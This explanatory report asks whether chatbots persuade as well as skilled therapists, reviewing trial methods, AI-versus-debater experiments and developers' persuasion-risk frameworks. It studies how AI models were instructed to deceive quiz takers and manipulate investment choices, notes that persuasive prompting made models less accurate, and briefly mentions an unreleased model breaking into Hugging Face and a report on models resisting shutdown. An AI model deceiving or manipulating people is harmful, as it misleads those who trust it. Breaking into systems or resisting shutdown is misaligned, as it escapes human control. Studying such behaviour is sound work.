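# Do chatbots persuade people as well as skilled therapists and counsellors do?

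## What it means for a therapist or a chatbot to persuade someone

Psychotherapists and counsellors treat distress mainly by talking with people. Over weeks or months, a client may come to think differently about herself, feel less anxious or low, and make decisions she had put off. Many people now have similar conversations with chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Most chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to reply to users.

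There is no single answer yet to whether chatbots persuade people as well as skilled practitioners do. A skilled practitioner here means a trained therapist or counsellor whose past clients have improved more than average, which a licence does not guarantee. In text, chatbots have done better than trained human persuaders at changing political opinions and raising donations. There is less evidence about therapy, and many of the studies compare the chatbot with a weak alternative, such as no help at all. It is also unclear how much the ability to change someone's mind about tax policy carries over to helping a depressed person get out of bed.

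"Persuade" also has several meanings. Writers on medical ethics often reserve it for influence through reasons and arguments. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes the standard classification, in which coercion removes a person's choice altogether and manipulation covers everything between coercion and argument. *Paternalistic persuasion* uses the word in nearly the opposite sense. There, a persuaded patient consents to a treatment while still preferring another, whereas a convinced patient has changed his mind. Experimenters define persuasion more broadly, as the change in a belief, mood or decision that a conversation causes, measured against a comparison group. By that definition, both therapists and canvassers persuade people, and the size of the effect doesn't show whether they used fair means.

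### Beliefs, moods and habits

Beliefs are the easiest of these to measure. A researcher asks people before and after the conversation how far they agree with a statement, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The statement could be political ("The minimum wage should rise") or personal ("My colleagues think I am incompetent"). Someone who goes from 80 to 70 has moved 10 percentage points (pp). The rating takes seconds, which is probably one reason so much of the evidence on chatbots concerns opinions.

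Many clinical trials measure mood with two short questionnaires. On one of them, the PHQ-9, patients rate how often they had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. A Swedish trial with young refugees, *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, lists 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and cites a suggestion that a change of 5 points matters clinically.

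The GAD-7 likewise measures anxiety, with seven items such as "feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" and totals from 0 to 21. *Anxiety and depression among patients with migraine*, a Malaysian study, counts 10 to 14 as moderate and 15 or more as severe. When Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues developed the scale in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, they collected questionnaires from 2,740 patients at 15 American clinics. Mental health professionals interviewed 965 of those patients by telephone within a week, so the team could check the questionnaire against the interviews. The scores are still self-reports, and a patient who wants to please a likeable therapist can report a lower score without feeling any better.

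Researchers can measure decisions and habits by recording what people do, such as whether someone donated, booked an appointment or left a job, or on how many of the past 30 days a client drank. These measures take longer and cost more to collect, and some people drop out before the data are complete.

A conversation can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Miller and Rollnick (2013) point out in *Conversations about Change* that most people who smoke or drink too much already know the harm it does them. Their beliefs therefore have little room to improve. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank retold an old joke about a man who spent several years in psychoanalysis for a stutter and declared himself cured, although he still stuttered, because he now knew why.

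### Therapy as persuasion

Frank's *Persuasion and Healing*, first published in 1961, makes the best-known case for treating therapy as a form of persuasion. Its third edition likens many therapies to rhetoric. Drug and Alcohol Findings (2016), a digest of treatment research, calls the book the most influential early account of "common factors", the idea that therapies work mostly through what they share.

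Frank (1975) argues in *General Psychotherapy* that people seldom seek therapy because of symptoms alone. They come when they are demoralised, meaning that they feel unable to cope with a problem that they and those around them expect them to handle. In his account, every therapy offers a confiding relationship with someone who believes the patient can recover, in a setting apart from daily life. It also supplies an explanation of the trouble and a procedure, based on that explanation, in which both parties take an active part. The explanation must convince the patient, so healers draw it from what their culture already believes, such as demonology in the Middle Ages or science in the twentieth-century United States. Frank's daughter and later co-author, the psychiatrist Julia Frank (2025), writes in *Psychotherapy, Pharmacotherapy, and the Common Ingredients of Healing* that the theory has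 to be plausible to patient and therapist but need not be true.

Some of the support was experimental. Jerome Frank and his co-workers found that a therapist could more easily shift patients' attitudes toward concepts important to them when ether had put the patients in an excited state. Ether also causes confusion, so the team repeated the experiment with inhaled adrenaline and got essentially the same result. But much of the case rested on researchers' failure to show that one school of therapy outperformed another. In *How Psychotherapy Heals*, Frank (1974) conceded that the research methods might just have been too crude to find a difference.

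*Persuasion in Psychotherapy* accepts that persuasion plays an important role in therapy but rejects the claim that it is the only or main cause of change, because this doesn't explain why some people are easier to persuade than others or how clients carry a new attitude from the consulting room into the rest of their lives.

Another objection is that an advocate tries to bring the listener round to the advocate's own view, while a therapist is supposed to serve the client's goals. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) say it would be unethical to use their counselling method to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or obtain consent to take part in research. This difference is real, but it is much more one of purpose than of technique. Miller and Rollnick also advise that the client, rather than the helper, should voice the reasons for change,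 and they add that any successful salesperson knows this.

The difference in purpose affects how success can be measured. In an opinion experiment, the researcher decides beforehand which change in opinion counts as success, and in treatment for depression everyone agrees that a lower PHQ-9 score is better. But when a client is wondering whether to leave her husband, a counsellor who doesn't want to influence her choice may go through the arguments on both sides with her. A large shift towards leaving or staying would not in itself count as success. Researchers would instead have to measure whether she reached a decision and whether she still endorsed it a year later.

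### One worry, talked through three ways

Martin, an invented client, lost his place while presenting figures at work. He believes his colleagues now think he is incompetent, and rates the strength of that belief at 85 out of 100. Since then he has skipped the weekly meeting.

A practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) would help Martin examine and test the thought, and change the habits that sustain it. One of the main tools is Socratic questioning, which Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, divides into four stages. Martin's therapist starts with informational questions, asking who was there and what happened after he lost his place. He says that there were eleven people, that he found the slide again after a few seconds, and that his face was burning. She listens with sympathy, and also for what he leaves out. So far he has described only how it felt to him, so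 she asks what the others said. He tells her that his manager wanted a copy of the slides. She writes a summary of all this in Martin's exact words, since a paraphrase would make him wonder what she meant. Then she asks what he makes of the list and how it fits with his original belief. Martin supposes that people who had written him off wouldn't have asked for the slides, and he now puts the belief at 55.

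The therapist never told Martin that he was wrong. Padesky has argued since 1993 that therapists should use Socratic questioning to guide discovery, not to change minds, although a therapist who chooses which gap to ask about is hardly neutral. Padesky now also prefers action to talk where possible. For example, Martin might give the opening of his presentation again in the session, watch a video of it, and compare it with how he had pictured himself.

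A counsellor using motivational interviewing (MI) would start with the missed meetings instead. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing*, define MI as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. Martin says he ought to go back to the meetings but can't face them. Practitioners call the first half of that sentence change talk and the second half sustain talk, and the counsellor's skill lies in drawing out more change talk. She asks why he would want to go back, how he might manage it, what his best reasons are and how important it is to him. Martin says he misses knowing what is going on, and that he could sit beside a friend. The counsellor briefly summarises his reasons and asks what he thinks he'll do. He thinks he'll try this Thursday. She has given him no facts and has barely discussed the belief about incompetence.

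Someone arguing from facts would do nearly all the talking. He would tell Martin that audiences notice nerves far less than speakers imagine, that the figures were correct, and that avoiding meetings tends to make the fear worse. Even if all of this is true, Miller and Rollnick would expect Martin's reply to begin with "Yes, but", because he already holds the arguments on both sides and is likely to defend one when a helper takes up the other. They call the urge to put people straight the "righting reflex". In an exercise they have run with trainees around the world, people hear from a partner why and how they should change. Perhaps one in 20 finds this helpful, and most feel annoyed, defensive or discouraged.

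That exercise is weak evidence against factual argument in general, because the partner exhorts and lectures. A calm, accurate argument that answers a person's particular doubts might work much better. Evidence for the questioning style is also limited. A research review, *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), found that Socratic questioning reduced depression from one session to the next, especially in patients with a pessimistic bias, but identified no research on whether patients were better off at the end of therapy.

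Miller and Rollnick describe a trial of motivational interviewing that found virtually no effect on drug use. The therapists followed a rigid manual that required a plan for change at the end of the single session, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients went along with the plan and then abstained almost completely for a year. Among the rest, the commitment they expressed fell back to zero when planning began, and they kept using drugs often, though half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have noticed these clients backing away and dropped the plan.

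The older chatbots had the same limitation as that manual. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, matched keywords and rephrased users' statements as questions. Woebot, a CBT app, led people through a decision tree of mostly prewritten replies. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* (Hawke, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early trial used this design. A chatbot built on a language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can change course when Martin hesitates, but its makers cannot check every sentence in advance.

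### What a trial subtracts

Suppose Martin feels better after a month with a chatbot. He might have felt better anyway, because people tend to look for help when they are at their worst, and many recover without it. Frank cites a study of thirty people with phobias who had no treatment for five years and improved at the same rate as treated patients in two other studies.

A randomised comparison deals with this by choosing at random who gets the chatbot. With enough people, this makes the groups alike on average in age, severity, motivation and anything else nobody measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the cause is something that only one group received.

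The comparison group determines what that something is. People in a waiting-list control receive no treatment until the study ends, so the comparison subtracts natural recovery and the effect of filling in questionnaires. It may also subtract a little of the effect of hope, since people on waiting lists often improve before anyone sees them, as Julia Frank notes. The attention, routine and expectation of benefit that come with treatment remain in the result. An active control removes much of this by giving people a similar experience without the ingredient being tested, such as the same number of chats with a program that discusses sleep and diet but never questions their beliefs.

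The choice of comparison can determine how effective a therapy appears. Jerome Frank's group repeatedly found that a placebo pill reduced psychiatric symptoms about as much, on average, as three different forms of psychotherapy. Those therapies could have looked impressive compared with a waiting list, but would have shown almost no benefit over the placebo.

Trials report their results on different scales, so reviewers convert them into a standardised difference, written *d*, or *g* in a version that corrects for small samples. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

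*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

In a hypothetical trial, three groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 15. After two months the waiting list averages 13, the active control 11 and the chatbot group 9, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. The chatbot's advantage is 4 points over the waiting list (*d* = 0.8) and 2 points over the active control (*d* = 0.4). If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.4 means that the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 66% of the active control group. The chatbot users' scores fall by 6 points, which exceeds the 5-point threshold for a clinically meaningful change, but only 2 of those points are due to the ingredient being tested.

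Standardised differences also depend on who took part. A 2-point advantage that gives *d* = 0.4 in one group gives *d* = 0.8 in a group whose scores vary half as much. So if a chatbot and a therapist each outperform a waiting list by 0.8 in separate trials with different patients, that does not establish that they are equally effective. To test whether they are, researchers must randomly assign people to one or the other and decide beforehand the largest difference they will count as equivalent.

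## What counts as equal, better and superhuman

Researchers have to decide whom the chatbot should equal before they can decide how large a difference to accept. "Human-level" could refer to any of the people below, and some are much harder to match.

| Comparator | In therapy | In political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | A sympathetic friend | A member of the public, paid by the hour |
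| Average professional | A typical licensed therapist | A working canvasser |
| Top professional | A therapist whose clients improve far more than most | A champion debater |
| Best human alive | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human with tools | A therapist who drafts replies with a chatbot's help | A campaigner who does the same |

A skilled practitioner ranks between the average professional and the best. A chatbot that only matched newly licensed counsellors would not have matched a skilled one, though it might still be useful to a clinic with a long waiting list. Nobody can say who the best therapist is, because therapists see different clients in private and don't compete directly, as chess players do to earn their ratings. The last row is also uncertain, since a chatbot's suggestions might improve a therapist's work or merely distract her.

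The word "human" can also mislead, because the human persuader in a study may be a recording. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that chatbots can be as persuasive as humans. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, the human persuader was a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. The team picked this video because it had worked well in earlier research. But the teacher couldn't answer objections, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with someone who could.

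Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made more of the comparisons in the table. They tested AI models against random laypeople, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, some of whom returned after coaching. They disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send AI-written text, so they did not test humans with tools. Hackenburg's (2026) talk about this research, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, has the phrase "superhuman persuasion" in its subtitle. Strictly, that means persuasion stronger than the best humans achieve at the same task under stated conditions. World champions are the best at winning debates, which is not quite the same task as changing a stranger's mind by text. The researchers acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might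 do better.

### How many humans would do better

Beating the average professional is compatible with losing to many individual professionals. How many depends on how much they differ from one another. Let μ be the average effect that professionals achieve, σ the standard deviation of their effects, and *a* the effect of the chatbot. If the professionals' effects follow a bell curve, the share of them who exceed the chatbot is

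share = 1 − Φ((*a* − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its average.

In an invented example, professionals shift opinions by 6 pp on average, with a standard deviation of 2 pp, and a chatbot shifts them by 9 pp. The chatbot is then (9 − 6) ÷ 2 = 1.5 standard deviations above the average professional. Φ(1.5) is about 0.93, so about 7% of professionals, or about 67 in a profession of 1,000, would still do better than the chatbot, even though its effect is 50% larger than the average professional's. For fewer than one in 1,000 to do better, its effect would have to be more than 12.2 pp.

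The share of professionals who would beat the same chatbot depends heavily on the standard deviation, σ. It would be 23% if σ were 4, but only about 0.1% if σ were 1. In both cases, the chatbot could be reported as "50% more persuasive than experts".

σ is hard to measure because luck makes professionals look more different than they are. Suppose each of them talks to 20 people, and the changes in those people's opinions have a standard deviation of 10. Chance alone then gives the professionals' averages a variance of 10² ÷ 20 = 5. Adding the real variance of 2² = 4 makes 9, so the observed standard deviation is 3. Putting 3 into the formula would suggest that 16% of professionals beat the chatbot, when the true figure is 7%. The extra professionals mostly happened to get easy listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to separate chance from real differences between professionals.

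Anyone who tries to identify skilled therapists from their records has the same problem. Some therapists with excellent results were lucky in their clients, and their next clients will improve less. The bell curve is also an assumption, and it matters most at the extremes. Researchers can learn a good deal about the average therapist from data on 50 of them, but very little about the best in 100,000.

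### When "no difference" means equal

Once researchers have chosen what to compare the chatbot with, they can estimate the difference in persuasion between the two. They usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95% of repeated studies.

A study shows superiority if the whole interval lies on the chatbot's side of zero. Non-inferiority requires only that the unfavourable end of the interval stay within the margin, the largest shortfall the researchers agreed in advance to count as "no worse". Equivalence requires both ends to stay within the margin. Many researchers use a 90% interval for equivalence, which is slightly more lenient than the 95% interval used here.

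Here are three invented trials comparing a chatbot with therapists, with a margin of 2 PHQ-9 points. The difference is how much more depression scores fell with the chatbot than with the therapists, so a negative number means the therapists did better.

| Trial | Difference | 95% interval | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −4.0 to +3.0 | No | No | No |
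| B | −1.0 | −1.8 to −0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | +1.6 | +0.4 to +2.8 | Yes | Yes | No |

Trial A was too small to show whether the chatbot and the therapists are equal. Its interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the interval also includes a 4-point advantage for the therapists, which is twice the margin. Almost any two treatments will show "no significant difference" if few enough people take part.

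In trial B the therapists did significantly better, but the chatbot still counts as equivalent because the therapists' advantage is unlikely to exceed 1.8 points. In trial C the chatbot did better, perhaps by more than 2 points, so the result supports superiority but not equivalence.

Real studies produce similar patterns. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.349, a difference that was far from significant (*p* = 0.601). That alone would not show that they were equally persuasive, but the experiment was large, and the published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.07 for the difference, so any real gap was probably no more than a fifth of either effect. In a second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds moved opinions by 0.059 points more than a newer chatbot did (*p*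 = 0.018), a small but detectable difference like the one in trial B.

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters, the difference between its persuasive effect and that of coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. This result counts as equivalence if the largest acceptable gap is 2 points, but not if it is 1 point.

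So a lot depends on the margin, which should be well below the benefit that therapy is known to add for similar patients. In the earlier hypothetical trial, the ingredient being tested lowered PHQ-9 scores by only 2 points more than an active control did. If a therapist's method adds just 2 points, a chatbot that lacked everything specific to that method could fall 2 points short and come very close to passing with a 2-point margin. That margin would be too wide, even though it is less than half the 5-point change that may matter to an individual patient.

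If clients skip sessions, never open the app or fill in questionnaires at random, the two groups will tend to end up with similar results. This makes a good treatment harder to recognise in a superiority trial, but it can help a poor treatment pass a non-inferiority trial.

### Better per conversation, per pound or in total

A chatbot might be called superhuman because it has a larger effect per conversation, achieves more per hour or pound, or talks to so many people that its total effect exceeds what any person could achieve. The percentile formula above covers only the effect per conversation.

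Suppose a therapist lowers clients' PHQ-9 scores by 6 points over twelve sessions at £60 each, and a chatbot costing £20 per user lowers them by 2. The therapist is three times as effective per client, but her treatment costs £120 for each point of improvement, against £10 for the chatbot. If she treats 80 clients a year and the chatbot has 10,000 users, her clients improve by a total of 480 points and the chatbot's users by 20,000. But adding up points can be misleading, because a person whose score falls by 6 will probably notice the difference, while three people whose scores each fall by 2 may not.

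Whether a per-hour comparison is fair depends on what it is meant to measure. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Slowing the AI down makes sense if the aim is to find out which partner chooses better words, but not if the aim is to find out which has more influence in a 14-minute chat, because speed is then part of the AI's ability.

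Cost and reach depend on getting people to talk. Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on advertisements inviting people to chat with their bot and got 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each including computing. They assumed that every hundred conversations would win five lasting supporters, which works out to $74 per persuaded voter. Two other ways of recruiting people lowered this to $53 and $48. They estimated $100 for an ordinary video advertisement.

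That comparison depends heavily on assumptions about real-life effects. Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would keep only 1% of its experimental effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted, and they did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter, far less than the chatbot. They chose the low figure because campaigns often have minimal effects, and they acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

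Getting people to talk to the bot was a bigger obstacle. Even with an offer of $1, fewer than one in 100 people who saw the invitation exchanged at least two messages with it. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are more persuasive, but they can't persuade people who never start a conversation. Someone looking for help with depression has more reason to start one than a voter does.

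### How developers define a dangerous level of persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". In the post, which appears in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he did not specify which humans AI would surpass, or at what. He mentioned "very strange outcomes" but did not elaborate on them, as Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* noted. The forecast now looks good for text conversations about policy, given AI's results against elite debaters, but it remains untested for most other kinds of persuasion. By October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional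 takeover.

Two months after Altman's post, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Persuasion was one of four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Being "superhuman" depends instead on the share of human persuaders a model can beat. No human comes close to the critical level, so a chatbot could beat every human persuader and still fall far below it.

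Measuring progress towards superhuman persuasion was also difficult. Chen and colleagues criticised OpenAI for basing its o1 model's "medium" risk rating for political persuasion mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive its messages were. Such judgements rarely correlate with actual changes in attitude.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. Under the new rules, the company tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also said that many of the risks of persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its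 usage policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, found this unconvincing. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he agreed that persuasion often calls for a response from society, but said the company should still monitor it. His objection seems right as far as measurement goes. A capability may be worth tracking even if it can't kill thousands of people, and OpenAI's framework already had a "research" category for capabilities that fell short of the criteria, though it left persuasion out of that category as well.

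OpenAI returned to the subject in a weaker form in May 2026, when it published a separate document to meet its obligations under Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", such as election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

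In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that two events prompted the rewrite. An upcoming model called Astra had approached the critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither event involved persuasion. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September assessment of Astra, still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework.

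Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Because the threshold depends on harm, a chatbot would not reach it just by treating depression better than any therapist.

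*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that an AI company ran to develop tests for such manipulation, with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told the AI to manipulate participants' investment decisions and their preferences for dietary supplements, among other things. The AI was least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. If the same is true of honest persuasion, a single score for "persuasiveness" may not mean much.

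The April 2026 revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps harmful manipulation as one of its critical risks. It adds a lower warning level for some dangers, including biological weapons, but not yet for manipulation.

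## The view that chatbots already persuade better than skilled humans

One view is that chatbots already persuade people better than therapists and counsellors do. Its supporters argue that therapists and counsellors work mainly by talking, and that AI now persuades better in typed conversation than people who persuade for a living. If persuasion is a general skill, AI should also persuade better than therapists. The evidence that AI beats other expert persuaders is strong, but it is far less certain that persuasion is a general skill.

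### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Most of the evidence for this view comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, exchanged messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The partner was a human or an AI model, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

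The AI changed opinions more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people from Prolific, a website for survey participants | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 world championship debaters | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 pp |

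The figure for debaters comes from an analysis that pools the experiments. The debaters were 6.0 points behind when compared only with the AI models in their own experiment.

The humans had good reason to try hard. The experts chose their issues, researched them beforehand and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The debaters each had about five practice conversations with real participants, though nobody told them how persuasive they had been. The canvassers received the topics a week ahead and earned £140 an hour, plus prizes.

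The best and worst human groups were only 3.6 points apart, which is less than the AI's lead over the best group. After the researchers adjusted for luck, individuals within a group differed even less, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points, so by the percentile formula practically none of them would beat the AI. This is impressive for the AI, but it also suggests that the task leaves little room for human skill to make a difference, since world-class debaters did only a few points better than people recruited online.

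None of the human groups consisted of therapists or counsellors, and every persuader was a stranger to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from a friend or one's own doctor can be unusually effective, and that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts. This caveat applies to therapists, whom clients already trust by the fifth session.

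### Why the AI won

The AI replied almost instantly, and its replies were more than five times as long as the debaters'. Longer replies have room for more checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a pilot scheme. The AI made about 37 of these in a typical conversation, a number researchers call the claim density.

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still finished 4.1 points behind the AI. Their messages grew from 54 words to 59 but took 110 seconds instead of 95, so they were writing no faster than before.

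The researchers then delayed the AI's replies and adjusted its target length every day until its messages were, on average, about as long as a debater's. It now made about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect dropped by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and said they had learned correspondingly less. Their sense of being understood fell by only about 7 points.

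Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If claims accounted for the whole 4.2 points, each doubling would add about 2.6 points. A thirteenth claim would then add 0.3 points, and a thirty-eighth 0.1.

The data fit this account well. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and after adjusting for it the researchers found no difference between AI and humans. But these are correlations between group averages, and slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims at once. The data also don't show why claims help. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

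Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide better causal evidence because they assigned the AI's strategy at random. Their 76,977 British participants talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

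More information does not always make a chatbot more persuasive, though. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction to use information. Three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

The claims don't have to be true to persuade, either. In the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and participants whose partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to suspect it of lying. In *Levers*, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A therapist who changed a client's mind with false claims would have failed at the job, even if the client felt better.

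The humans were also held back by having to type. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, perhaps a quarter of normal speaking speed, and the rules stopped them from typing until their partner had replied. People who talk for a living would be at less of a disadvantage against the AI if they could speak. Even so, the tie is a strong result for the AI, because its messages were about as persuasive as those of coached world-class debaters even without its advantage in speed and length.

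### Stories, values and reflective listening

The comparison closest to counsellors' work is with humans who tried something other than facts, as most counsellors would. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying less on facts than on stories, the partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening, in which the listener says back what the other person seems to mean. These persuaders were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI and no more persuasive than the humans who relied on information.

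*Levers* has a similar result for AI. One of the strategies it tested was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement, asks about the other person's experiences and shares their own. This is probably the nearest thing in politics to motivational interviewing. Models told to use deep canvassing persuaded people less than models told only to be persuasive, as did models told to appeal to the listener's moral values.

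These results seem to count against the view that therapists change minds by listening well, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The human persuaders described their own strategies, and nobody checked whether a trained counsellor would recognise a debater's "reflective listening" as such. The persuaders also chose their own strategies, and may have turned to questions when a conversation was already going badly. A language model also has no experiences of its own to share when it uses deep canvassing.

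The task matters too. A participant who has no strong feelings about a planning law may only need to hear a good reason to change their mind. Martin, the client who stopped going to meetings, already has plenty of reasons to go back. Listening could be indispensable for him even if it does nothing for the participant. But the results do rule out the idea that warmth and good questions beat information in every conversation meant to change someone's mind.

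### Donations, and what was left months later

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for money, because people can change a rating on a screen without giving anything up. They worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

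People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more of their pound than the control group did, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave larger amounts. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This is the best evidence that the AI's advantage extends from opinions to actions. But it is an odd test of canvassers, who normally ask for regular donations in person. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also a very easy action. The AI's success in changing opinions would not have predicted this result. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 points, but its effects on attitudes and behaviour showed no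 sign of correlation.

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants to rate their opinions again. Among the 2,782 who did, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation study, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

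One conversation in ten months is a harsh test, and a single therapy session probably wouldn't do much better. Therapists see people repeatedly, and clients practise between sessions. The AI's advantage will matter in therapy only if it persists over repeated sessions and practice.

### When the listener learns to be wary

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) gives a first hint of what repetition does. In its experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Most had a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 other participants. The researchers told the partner whether to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

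Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was 3.5 points when persuaders were truthful and 10.3 points when they were deceptive. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% right. Claude raised this to 82% when truthful and lowered it to 55% when deceptive, while humans raised it to 78% and lowered it to 62%.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about a point with each later question, which would leave it at around 4 by the tenth. Much of this decline seems to have come from lost trust. After quiz takers had firmly resisted an attempt to mislead them, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A chatbot that was always truthful might keep its lead, since compliance with Claude's truthful advice hardly declined.

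A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall, although it was compared with the humans from the earlier experiment. So the result depends partly on the model. Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude won by expressing more conviction, because it used more words such as "completely" and "absolutely". But in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI used fewer such words than the humans and still won, which weakens that explanation.

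### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

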